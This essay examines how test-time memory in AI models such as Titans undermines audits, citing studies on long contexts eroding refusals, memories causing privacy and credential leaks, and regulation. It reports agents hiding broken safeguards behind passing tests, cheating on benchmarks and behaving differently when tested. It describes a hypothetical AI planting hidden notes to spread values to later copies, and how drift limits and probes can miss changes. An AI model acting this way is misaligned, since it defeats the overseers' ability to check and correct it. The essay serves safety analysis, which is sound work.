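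Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that this has many unexpected triggers. Users could supply some of them by accident. As an example of a poor learning environment, the post describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI authorship.

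The inner loss of a test-time memory may affect whether it could acquire such a general tendency. The end-to-end design learns by predicting the next token in its input, as in most fine-tuning, so a run of bad examples would train it to produce more of them. A Titans memory learns only to return a value for a key, and nobody has shown whether bad examples stored that way would affect unrelated answers.

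### The same text in a long prompt

Text in a prompt can change conduct too, so a fair test of a memory compares a model that has the memory with one that has the same text in its context. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on harmful tasks that required tools, with up to 200,000 tokens of padding added. With random tokens placed after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, but only by half according to the results section. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high, although it was tested less extensively.

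Random tokens contain nothing to learn, so length alone changed how often these models refused. The models also became less capable. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the extra refusals had little to do with safety training. For both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, performance fell more slowly when the padding came before the task, which is the better comparison for a memory because its history always comes before the current request.

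Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of meaningful text in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked models a set of questions, had them debate another model or read long documents, and then asked the same questions again. To test behaviour, they gave the models tasks in which each choice of action or tool implied a position. The table shows how often the position changed.

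| Model | Debate: stated belief | Debate: behaviour | Reading: stated belief | Reading: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |

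The debates covered moral dilemmas and borderline safety requests on which models from different companies often disagreed. Such answers should be easier to change than a refusal to help build a weapon. The reading tests used political texts of up to 80,000 words and 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control, and nobody tried to persuade the model. A model may answer the same question differently by chance, so the smaller shifts are weaker evidence than the larger ones.

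When one model tried to persuade another, the second model's stated beliefs changed early, while the change in its behaviour kept growing over ten rounds. An auditor who stopped after two rounds and asked the second model for its opinions would have missed much of the change in its behaviour.

These studies support the view that test-time memory is another form of context, but they make that view less reassuring. A long context can change a model's refusals, opinions and choices of action while its weights stay frozen, so a memory that only acts like a long context can be expected to change them too.

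### A fixed model with a growing memory

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing f(W, M, x) directly, although their assistant's memory was text. They kept the model fixed, gave an office assistant a growing series of harmless tasks, and saved its memory every 200 interactions. They then gave the assistant the same 40 requests with each saved memory, without letting the requests update that memory.

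They counted a violation only if the response was unsafe with the memory and safe without it, and if they could trace the unsafe content to the memory. The comparison without memory is essential, because a simple count over time can make violations with other causes look like effects of memory. When they ran an assistant on 1,867 emails from an employee of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, violations accumulated with or without the memory because the emails themselves became more sensitive.

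With that control in place, violations usually still rose as the memory grew. In two simulated workplaces, a medical practice and a university registrar's office, memory systems that searched widely through old material had violation rates as high as about 30% to 50%. The rate for a system that kept to recent material mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. Al-Tawaha and colleagues had chosen these requests because they caused trouble in a pilot, so the rates don't describe everyday use. Rates were lower for randomly chosen requests, but they also rose as the memory grew.

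In many of the violations, an assistant used a correct memory in the wrong situation. One assistant processed two emails that gave one employee £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000, and summarised the amounts as a range. When a third employee asked what to expect, it promised £20,000. An additive memory can make a similar mistake without a summary, because it blends values stored under similar keys.

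A second experiment is better evidence of a change in conduct. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested coding agents on 20 tasks. In each, the agent had earlier saved a note about how to do the job, and following the note would expose passwords or other credentials. The note stayed the same while the harmless material around it grew from nothing to 20,000 tokens. Exposures became more common in all seven combinations of model and platform. With GPT-5.4, they reached two of the 20 tasks on one platform and six on another. No agent flagged the problem. The numbers are small, but the agents' conduct became less safe even though the added material contained nothing they needed to recall.

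*The Memory Trap* (2026) found that agents can draw overly broad lessons from reasonable requests. After a user asked an agent to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up, it also skipped checks on high-stakes tasks. Requests for kindness led agents to approve incorrect work, and a legitimate repair to a software test led them to use passing tests to hide broken safeguards. On ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that gives models opportunities to cheat, stronger Claude models with memory cheated more than weaker ones. Most of the experiments used one family of models and fairly short tasks.

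These agents remembered the request but lost its scope, the set of situations it was meant for. A neural memory might be more prone to this mistake. If "skip confirmation for the clean-up" and "skip confirmation for the payment" have similar keys, permission for one could partly carry over to the other, as happened with the two deadlines. Whether this happens in a trained Titans memory is unknown. Titan-Llama would be a convenient place to look because its code is public and it adds the memory to a frozen model already trained to follow instructions.

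### The claim that audits expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that an evaluation of a model that keeps learning goes out of date. In pre-release tests, its hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. Six months of learning from users might change any of these results, and the auditor's report would then no longer describe the model in use. Chan applies the same reasoning to model cards, the documents in which developers report test results. Those results come from a static model, so readers can't assume that they hold for a changing one.

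CodeBot's weights change, so in the notation above the auditor tested a different W. With Titans, the auditor tested the right W but only a few of the possible values of M. The report remains true of those memories, but they may not include the ones users go on to create. For this kind of design, time matters only because it produces longer histories.

Two of the ways CodeBot might change could also occur when W is frozen. A memory could store hacking techniques that security researchers had discussed with the assistant, though a small one would hold few of them. CodeBot could also behave more cautiously whenever it recognised a test. An empty memory, or one full of artificial conversations, might give a model an extra clue that an audit was under way.

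The erosion of CodeBot's refusals is harder to reproduce in Titans, because it depends on learning what satisfies users, and the key-value loss in Titans doesn't measure satisfaction. The memory could still store many conversations in which the model complied after a user objected, and these might act like examples in a prompt.

### Causal chains that nobody can rehearse

Alex Mallen makes a stronger case against audits in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*. Memetic spread means that a value passes from one copy of an AI to others, in this case through their long-term memory. Mallen imagines an AI that occasionally dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does little about this, but sometimes it writes a note in a memory that people can't read, to make later copies care more about the issue. Some of those copies write further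 notes, and the rare attitude gradually becomes common and lasting.

An audit could easily miss the start of this process. If one session in 10,000 produces such a note, an audit of 1,000 sessions has less than a 10% chance of including one. A million sessions after release would produce about 100. Those notes affect at most 100 users if each user has a separate memory, but every later session may read them if all users share one.

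According to Mallen, giving the model a large artificial memory before release might not solve the problem. An auditor may be able to match the size of a real memory but not the process that formed it, in which each entry affected what the model did next and therefore what it stored next. Over months, this process selects which entries survive. Mallen calls the risk speculative and knows of no clear example of it.

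Experiments by Al-Tawaha and colleagues bear on part of this argument. They shuffled the interactions before building the memory, which broke up the sequence of events, and the rise in violations persisted in most of the memory systems. One system that stores memories in a tree did much better after a full shuffle. In most systems, then, what had accumulated mattered more than the order in which it arrived, which makes artificial histories easier to construct. But the tasks were fixed in advance, so the assistant's actions couldn't change which tasks it received later. Mallen's argument depends on that kind of feedback.

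A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* doubts that new goals would arise this way, because they expect the selection of text memories during use to be weaker and more benign than reinforcement learning. They think that if training hasn't produced a desire for power, ordinary use is very unlikely to do so. They add that this argument is weaker if a developer worked hard to prevent scheming during training and did nothing about it afterwards.

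Mallen's example also fits a Titans model less well, because it requires an AI that can choose to leave a note. A Titans model makes no separate decision to write, since every token passes through the update rule. It could still influence its memory through the text it generates and the internal activations from which it computes keys and values.

### How far the replies go

Auditors already face this problem with long contexts, as the evidence on refusals and beliefs shows. But that is more a reason to test all models for longer than to leave memory out of the audit. A context window also has a maximum length and holds text that anyone can read, whereas a memory can keep absorbing text indefinitely.

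A better reply is that the memory can be reset. *METTA* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes the standard arrangement for test-time training, in which the memory's parameters return to their starting values at the start of each sequence. Every conversation then begins from the M₀ that the auditor tested, and the auditor needs to cover histories only up to the length of one sequence. Mallen also recommends periodic resets and separate memories, since the developer can nearly always return an AI to its original state. The drawback is that the user has to explain the grant application again after each reset.

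If the memory has to last, the developer can test it before release on invented histories. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used language models to write about 4,000 interactions for each workplace, and people checked that these contained no attacks. Tests on the real Enron emails showed the same upward trend and the same ranking of memory systems, but lower violation rates. Artificial histories may therefore be better for comparing the risks of different designs than for predicting how often each will fail.

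Such tests can take less computation with test-time memory than with a long prompt. By Cho and colleagues' figures, MoNe needs about 149 trillion operations to read 128,000 tokens into its memory and 0.64 trillion to answer a question from it. Reading the history once and asking 1,000 questions would therefore take about 789 trillion operations. The same small model needs 786 trillion to answer a single question with the whole text in its prompt, although reusing a saved KV cache would avoid most of the repeated work on later questions. In Titans, questions alter the memory, so the tester would need a fresh copy of it for each question.

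The tester also needs a way to judge the answers. Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which checks that a response stays the same when something irrelevant changes. A self-driving car, for example, should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night. For a memory, the rule would be

f(W, M, x) ≈ f(W, M₀, x)

for every request x that has nothing to do with the history. After a month of expense claims, the assistant should refuse to help with malware just as firmly as it did on the first day. Chan cautions that researchers haven't yet applied this method to models that keep learning and that it probably won't be enough. It also can't settle which changes are legitimate when the request does relate to the history.

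Developers might train for this stability. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* adds questions during post-training that teach the slow weights to form more useful memories. The method is meant to improve learning from context, but a developer could also ask questions about conduct after long artificial histories, so that the model learns to keep refusing the same requests as its memory fills.

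The remaining option is to test the memory again after release, using saved copies. These copies contain real histories, including any feedback between what the model did and what it stored. But Mallen notes that repeated audits take substantial resources, and the team that would run them may be busy with the next model. Finding the cause of a bad result may also be difficult. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, says that updates to memory held in parameters leave no audit trail showing where a change came from. An operator would have to keep one separately.

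### Where the gap is real

The size of the audit gap depends on how long the operator keeps the memory and how many people the operator lets write to it.

| How the operator uses the memory | Histories the audit has to represent | Audit gap |
|---|---|---|
| Clears it after each sequence | Single inputs, up to the maximum length | About the same as for a long context |
| Keeps it for one user, with fast forgetting | That user's recent text | Small, if tests confirm that old text stops mattering |
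| Keeps it for one user for months | Months of use, different for every user | Real, but each failure affects one user |
| Shares it among many users, with regular resets | Everything users wrote since the last reset | Real, and each failure can affect everyone |
| Shares it without resets, or moves its contents into the slow weights | Everything since release | Largest, because the tested starting point may never return |

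Fast forgetting can narrow the gap considerably. In ParaTTT's slowest-decaying layer, stored information has a half-life of about 350 tokens, so less than 0.1% of its original strength is left after 3,500 tokens. A test history of that length would cover nearly everything the memory still held directly. An auditor would also need some longer tests, because the model might carry older material forward by repeating it in its own output. But a memory that forgets this quickly is of little use to someone who mentions a deadline on Monday and asks about it on Thursday, so products advertised as remembering their users will need memory that fades more slowly and is harder to test.

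If all users share one memory, it could spread one user's bad example to everyone else, but an auditor would have only one current state to copy and test. With a million private memories, each may go wrong in a different way, and most would never be examined.

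## Whether checks during use can take the place of the audit

If a million users each have a private memory, most of what anyone can learn about a particular memory has to come from checks during use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes several, including limits on drift, logs of what a model has learned, and continuous certification instead of a single approval. It concedes that none is fully developed. Some should be easier with test-time memory than with a model that rewrites all its weights, because an operator can copy, test and wipe the memory separately.

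### Resetting the memory

The simplest safeguard is to restore the memory's starting values after each session. This takes almost no computation and is already normal for the delta-rule layers in released models. *PathNavigate* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system that answers questions about microscope slides of breast tissue. For each slide, the system creates a new memory, a small network with a Titans-style update. The memory has to learn what is typical of that slide, so the system updates it on each of the first 100 image tiles before starting to single out unusual ones.

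A reset also can't undo what an assistant has already done. If the assistant saved a mistaken rule in a text file, reading that file in the next session would put the rule back into its memory. And a reset doesn't protect anyone during the session, which may last days when an agent is working on a long task.

### Snapshots and replay

An operator can also save copies of the memory at intervals and log the history between them. Testers load a copy, ask their questions and discard it. The test doesn't change the memory in use, which removes part of Chan's worry that models will adapt to repeated evaluations. The worry still applies if developers keep adjusting the system until its copies pass.

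Snapshots help engineers find the cause of a change. Suppose an assistant refused a certain request in January but complies in October, and the operator has 300 daily snapshots. Testing the middle one shows which half of the period contains the change. Repeating this finds the day in at most nine tests, and engineers can then replay that day's log with different passages left out. The method works for a change that appears once and stays, but not for a refusal that weakens slightly every week, because the change didn't happen on a single day.

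The storage that snapshots need depends on the design. A MoNe memory takes up about 29 megabytes, so one snapshot for each of a million users needs 29 terabytes. MemoryLLM's pool takes up about 2 gigabytes, so the same number of snapshots needs 2 petabytes. The log is smaller, at roughly 24 megabytes of text after 300 days for a user who exchanges 20,000 tokens a day. But replaying it means running the model on all 6 million tokens again, with the same software and, for MemoryLLM, the same random deletions. Weekly snapshots would limit a replay to 140,000 tokens. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that keeping many snapshots may become too expensive for agents with large memories.

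Al-Tawaha and colleagues tried the testing half of this method on text memories. Their results show that testing can reveal a trend, at least for requests that testers already suspect will cause trouble. It would miss a change that doesn't show up in the responses to the requests tested.

### A limit on distance from the audited memory

The Initiative suggests keeping a deployed model within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, with automatic re-testing if it drifts too far. For a memory M and its audited state M₀, the simplest rule is

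‖M − M₀‖ ≤ d

The left side is the straight-line distance between the two sets of numbers, and d is the limit. This distance takes very little compute to calculate, but it can be a poor measure of behavior.

Suppose an assistant has a memory of two numbers. Before making a payment, it queries the memory with (1, 0) and asks the user to confirm if the result is above zero. The audited memory is (0.1, 0), and the limit is 1.

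| Memory | Distance from audited memory | Result for a payment | Asks first? | Triggers a new test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0 | 0.1 | Yes | No |
| (−0.1, 0) | 0.2 | −0.1 | No | No |
| (0.1, 20) | 20 | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |

A change of only 0.2 removes the safeguard without triggering a test. In the last row, the memory has only stored a report deadline, 20, under the key (0, 1), but the operator gets a false alarm. A limit of 0.1 would catch the dangerous change, but almost any stored fact would exceed it too.

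It would be better to measure the assistant's decisions on a fixed list of requests. This catches the missing confirmation if the list includes payments. But suppose the query for a refund is (0.6, 0.8) and the memory moves to (0.1, −0.5). Payments still return 0.1, while refunds now return −0.34, down from 0.06. A list with only payments wouldn't show that the assistant has stopped asking for confirmation of refunds.

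In deeper memories, very different numbers can produce identical answers. If a memory multiplies its input by a and then by b, it gives the same output with a = b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1, though the two settings are about 9 apart. But a small gradient step changes the output about 50 times as much in the second setting, so the next input may change two memories very differently even if they pass exactly the same tests.

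Ma and colleagues came closest to testing this idea with their moving anchor, but they tested its effect on image quality, not conduct. A moving anchor also can't enforce a fixed limit on how far the memory gets from where it started. If the memory may move up to 1 unit from its position a week earlier, it can be 52 units from its starting point after a year.

Somebody also has to act on the alarm. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, recommends in its robustness guide that systems alert the people responsible and shut down automatically if nobody responds within a safe time. The guide's example, a system that ranks employees for promotion, has separate thresholds for qualities such as stability and sensitivity, along with a control group of test cases. Checking all of these takes more work than measuring a single distance, but the results are closer to what an operator needs to know.

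### Keeping the safety-relevant parts fixed

A developer could freeze the parts of a model that produce safe behaviour and let only the rest learn. This is difficult in an ordinary network because, as the Initiative points out, nothing separates "safety weights" from "capability weights". Chan cites research suggesting that skills depend on a broad foundation and are hard to isolate.

Titans already keeps everything except the memory fixed during use, which takes no extra computation, but the memory can still change how the whole system behaves.

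In *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, Mouchon (2026) froze a pretrained image encoder and trained only a simple classifier on top of it, which learned 50 groups of 20 classes one after another. By the end, the classifier recognised 25.9% of images from the five oldest groups, compared with 78.5% when it learned all the classes together. With a different encoder, the figures were 65.8% and 84.4%. Neither encoder had changed, so all the forgetting happened in the classifier. These were single runs and didn't involve safety, but they show that freezing the main model is not enough to keep a system's answers fixed.

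### Probes and classifiers on live activations

A probe can watch the model's activations while it works. In its simplest form, it computes

score = w · h + b

where h is a vector of activations, and w and b come from training on examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. A score above a threshold raises an alarm. If h has 4,096 numbers, the probe needs 4,096 multiplications for each token it checks, while a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. Chan notes that such probes perform about as well as classifiers built from language models, at a fraction of the cost. As of February 2026, however, researchers had not applied them to models that keep learning, and Chan thinks that they would probably not be enough on their own.

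A changing memory also changes h, which can make the probe's alarm threshold outdated. Suppose harmful requests score 0.8, harmless ones score 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. If a month of use lowers every score by 0.4, harmful requests score 0.4 and raise no alarm, even though the probe still ranks them above the harmless ones. The operator would have to recalibrate the threshold on recent snapshots.

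Mouchon found a similar problem in a system that estimates how unfamiliar an image is. Before calibration, an image of something new scored 0.39 for novelty, low enough for the model to treat it as partly familiar and start making up an answer. After calibration, new concepts scored about 1.0 and known ones about 0.14.

The same work suggests keeping the detector separate from the model it checks. Mouchon compared several ways of distinguishing concepts the system had been taught from new ones. A separate, frozen encoder gave the new concept the higher novelty score in 96.6% of pairs. The language model's stated confidence ranked 61.8% of pairs correctly, and a measure based on its token probabilities ranked 29.2% correctly, which is worse than chance. Each of the eight draws had only 15 known and 15 new concepts, and the detector measured novelty, not misconduct. Still, the result is a good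 reason not to rely on a model's own confidence to determine what it has been taught.

The Initiative would like to check a model's mechanisms directly. If researchers had found, say, 50 features that produce refusals, software could check them after every batch of updates and perhaps notice damage before the model's answers changed. The tools for this don't exist yet. With Titans, the fixed layers would keep their refusal features, so the useful test would be whether the memory stops those features from activating when they should.

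Checks on individual responses can catch instructions for a weapon, but they are less suited to finding patterns across many responses. An insurance tool might discriminate against a group of clients even though each decision looks reasonable by itself, and someone would have to compare the decisions to notice.

### Retraining on character or safety data

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests giving a model a small amount of character training each day before redeploying it. The proposal is modelled on Cursor's cycle of retraining and redeployment, which shows that frequent retraining is feasible for one specialised model, though Cursor's rewards concern coding. Chan's doubts about the cost of repeating alignment training apply even more strongly if every user has a separate version.

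In Mouchon's image experiments, a classifier that rehearsed examples from all its earlier groups recognised 83.7% of images from the oldest groups. When it rehearsed only the last five groups, it recognised 41.2%, which was worse than with no rehearsal at all. If the same is true of a model's conduct, a developer who retrains a model only on its latest failures could weaken older safeguards. The refresher would have to cover all the behaviour that matters, including refusals that nobody has tested recently.

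In Titans, retraining may also leave the existing memory stored under keys that the model no longer uses, if it changes the slow weights that compute keys and queries. It also produces a model that the original audit didn't cover. Training only the memory avoids the second problem, but results so far on altering the updates of trained memories are not encouraging.

### Separate entries in place of a trained network

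Mouchon's solution keeps new knowledge out of a trained memory. The paper argues that a memory that keeps updating its weights forgets whatever it stops rewriting, whereas an entry written once and never overwritten stays as it was. The first of Mouchon's two systems stores an image's embedding (the vector that represents it) only if the image is surprising enough. This halved the number of stored examples with no measurable loss of accuracy. The second adds a user's plain-text explanation to each embedding, so an operator could read an entry, find out who taught it and delete it. A filter can also examine what the system kept, which isn't possible with a network's weights.

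The separation isn't complete. During a "sleep" phase, the first system trains its classifier on the stored examples. The second merges its entries into more lasting ones, trains a component that recognises familiar concepts, and empties the original store. After learning 50 facts and completing this process, the second system correctly answered 99.2% of questions about them. Mouchon calls both systems proofs of concept and did not compare them with a trained Titans memory.

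Readable entries can still change how the model behaves. In the second system, a stored fact overrides what the model learned in training. This let Mouchon correct the model's figure for the height of Mont Blanc, but a user could insert a false figure in the same way. Retrieval may also miss the right entry when a question uses distant synonyms. But most of these failures leave something for an overseer to read.

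### Whether a log of surprise is a record of learning

Titans calculates a surprise for every token, so an operator could save the size of each one with very little extra work. PathNavigate uses a highly compressed record of this kind. Its memory scores each tile by the size of the gradient before any update. After the first 100 tiles, it takes a gradient step only when a tile scores more than one standard deviation above the average for those 100. The language model that writes the final answer receives a "Navigation Summary" of four numbers: the mean surprise, its standard deviation, the share of highly surprising tiles and the number of regions selected for a closer look.

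The system answered 56.3% of 735 questions correctly with the summary and 54.8% without it, a difference of about 11 questions. The summary may be useful context, but it doesn't describe what the memory learned, since two slides with quite different abnormalities could have the same summary.

A log with a value for every token would have the same basic weakness, because different content can produce the same value. If the one-number Titans memory holds 0, storing 1 and storing −1 both produce a gradient of size 2. In the same way, "Ask before paying" and "don't ask before paying" could look identical in the log. The log also doesn't show how much the gates let the memory store, or how much of it later updates erased. In PathNavigate, an unsurprising tile causes no gradient step but shrinks every number in the memory by 0.1%. After about 700 such tiles, the old content has shrunk by half,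 and a list of surprising events wouldn't explain why. The inner loss may also be a poor guide to what a memory does.

Surprise is more useful for deciding where to look. When Yang and colleagues replaced the regions chosen by surprise with random ones, accuracy fell to 49.5%. An operator who kept the full text could likewise use surprise to choose passages for a person to read. But a user who taught an assistant a bad habit in many small steps might never produce a large surprise.

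### The EU AI Act and systems that continue to learn

The European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as tools for screening job applicants and some medical devices. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must carry out a conformity assessment, and a "substantial modification" requires a new one. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains the test in Article 3(23). A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

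Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the provider must have assessed the changes at the time of the conformity assessment.

Suppose a recruiting tool has a Titans memory. The provider can document its slow weights, update rule and reset schedule. Its future performance is harder to document because it depends on the applications the tool will process. In CERRE's reading, the changes have to stay within the limits of the risk assessment. The provider might therefore commit to a maximum difference in error rates between men and women, and use long artificial histories of applications to show that the tool stays within it. The exception then works like a distance limit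 that measures performance instead of weights. If the difference exceeds the limit, the memory's learning could count as a substantial modification.

Article 15(4) also requires developers of these systems to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This would matter for a recruiting tool that wrote its own rankings into its memory and used them to judge the next applicants.

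CERRE gives an example of a change that each assessment might miss. A hospital uses software from several vendors, and one program's estimate of surgical risk helps set the alarm thresholds in another. The first vendor updates its program within an approved plan. The second program may now receive scores outside the range its vendor tested, and its alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. A system with a changing memory could affect other software in the same way.

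The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the Act only after "significant changes in their designs", although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A memory that keeps changing under the same update rule arguably has the same design. If so, a private company's recruiting tool released before the deadline could keep learning for years without a conformity assessment.

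General-purpose assistants fit this system poorly. CERRE points out that they usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare a later version with. A company that turns one into a recruiting tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system, but it is less clear whether the same applies if personnel staff just start using it to compare candidates. It is even less clear if an agent takes on such a task that nobody assigned to it. The European Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

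Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission a year later. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the 2026 changes didn't postpone them. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) extends systemic risk assessment past a model's release. For the most capable models, this suits test-time memory better than a one-off approval, though it doesn't settle how many users' memories a developer has to examine.

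### Approving an update rule in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some changes to medical devices before manufacturers make them. Since the end of 2022, federal law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application. In its guidance for AI devices, the agency asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Manufacturers also have to specify whether an update will be automatic and whether it will apply to every device or only to particular sites or patients.

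For a heart monitor that adapts its alarms to each patient, a plan might let the alarm threshold move within a fixed range, require every new setting to be tested on the same set of recordings, and require the previous setting to be restored if the monitor misses too many emergencies. The regulator would be approving the update rule and its limits rather than a single fixed version of the device.

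This arrangement suits a memory that updates once a night better than one that changes with every token. A Titans memory would need a waiting area, where new writes had no effect until they passed a test. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a related method in which the system applies an update only after a monitor has approved the output. Holding writes back would slow learning, and a deadline the user had just mentioned might not be available until the test was over. Medical devices also have a defined purpose and errors that a manufacturer can count. A protocol is much harder to write for a general assistant that helps with both grant applications and family disputes.

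### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must also explain how they decide when a modification is substantial. This duty fits naturally when a developer chooses to release a new version. It is much less certain whether a memory's gradual changes could ever amount to a substantially modified version, and the developer's own criteria may largely decide that.

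Wilf-Townsend argues that learning during use makes compute thresholds a less reliable sign of what a model can do. Even training all 100 billion parameters of an assistant on a user's 6 million tokens would take only about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or one 28-millionth of California's threshold. So a small model could gain a dangerous skill through use without coming noticeably closer to the limit.

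New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days. Both duties begin with an incident, so they don't cover drift that hasn't yet led to one. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. These audits happen whether or not anyone decides that a model has changed, but a yearly review of a developer could easily leave out the memories of individual users.

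### Liability when users change the model

Wilf-Townsend's example of an insurance agent who unintentionally teaches a tool to discriminate shows how difficult it can be to assign blame. AI companies are convenient targets for regulation today because they understand and control their models, but learning during use would separate understanding from control. It would also weaken proposals to regulate the companies' practices instead of individual models, since important changes would happen after the companies had finished their work.

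Wilf-Townsend sees a strong argument for holding users responsible when they deliberately modify a model to break the law. But such users may be hard to identify or unable to pay damages, which leaves open how far the developer should be liable for a tool that was so easy to modify. Responsibility is even harder to assign when the change is accidental. Making the insurance agent liable would encourage caution, but it might also discourage people from using tools whose risks they can't assess.

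The AI Act partly addresses this by giving the provider's duties to a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system. It is doubtful whether ordinary use of a tool that learns should count as such a modification. If it did, the insurance agency might have to carry out a conformity assessment of software it didn't build and can't inspect. CERRE warns that, for general-purpose systems, a low threshold for modification could turn many ordinary users of AI into providers.

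Much may depend on where the memory is stored. A company that hosts it can monitor it, limit its updates and reset it, so it has less excuse for not doing so. A company whose customers keep the memory on their own computers can do much less. Wilf-Townsend adds that continuously monitoring individual versions would raise serious privacy concerns. These concerns apply especially to a log of everything a user has written. But in a dispute over the insurance tool, the log could be the best evidence. Experts could replay it with and without the agent's corrections and see whether the discrimination appeared in both cases.
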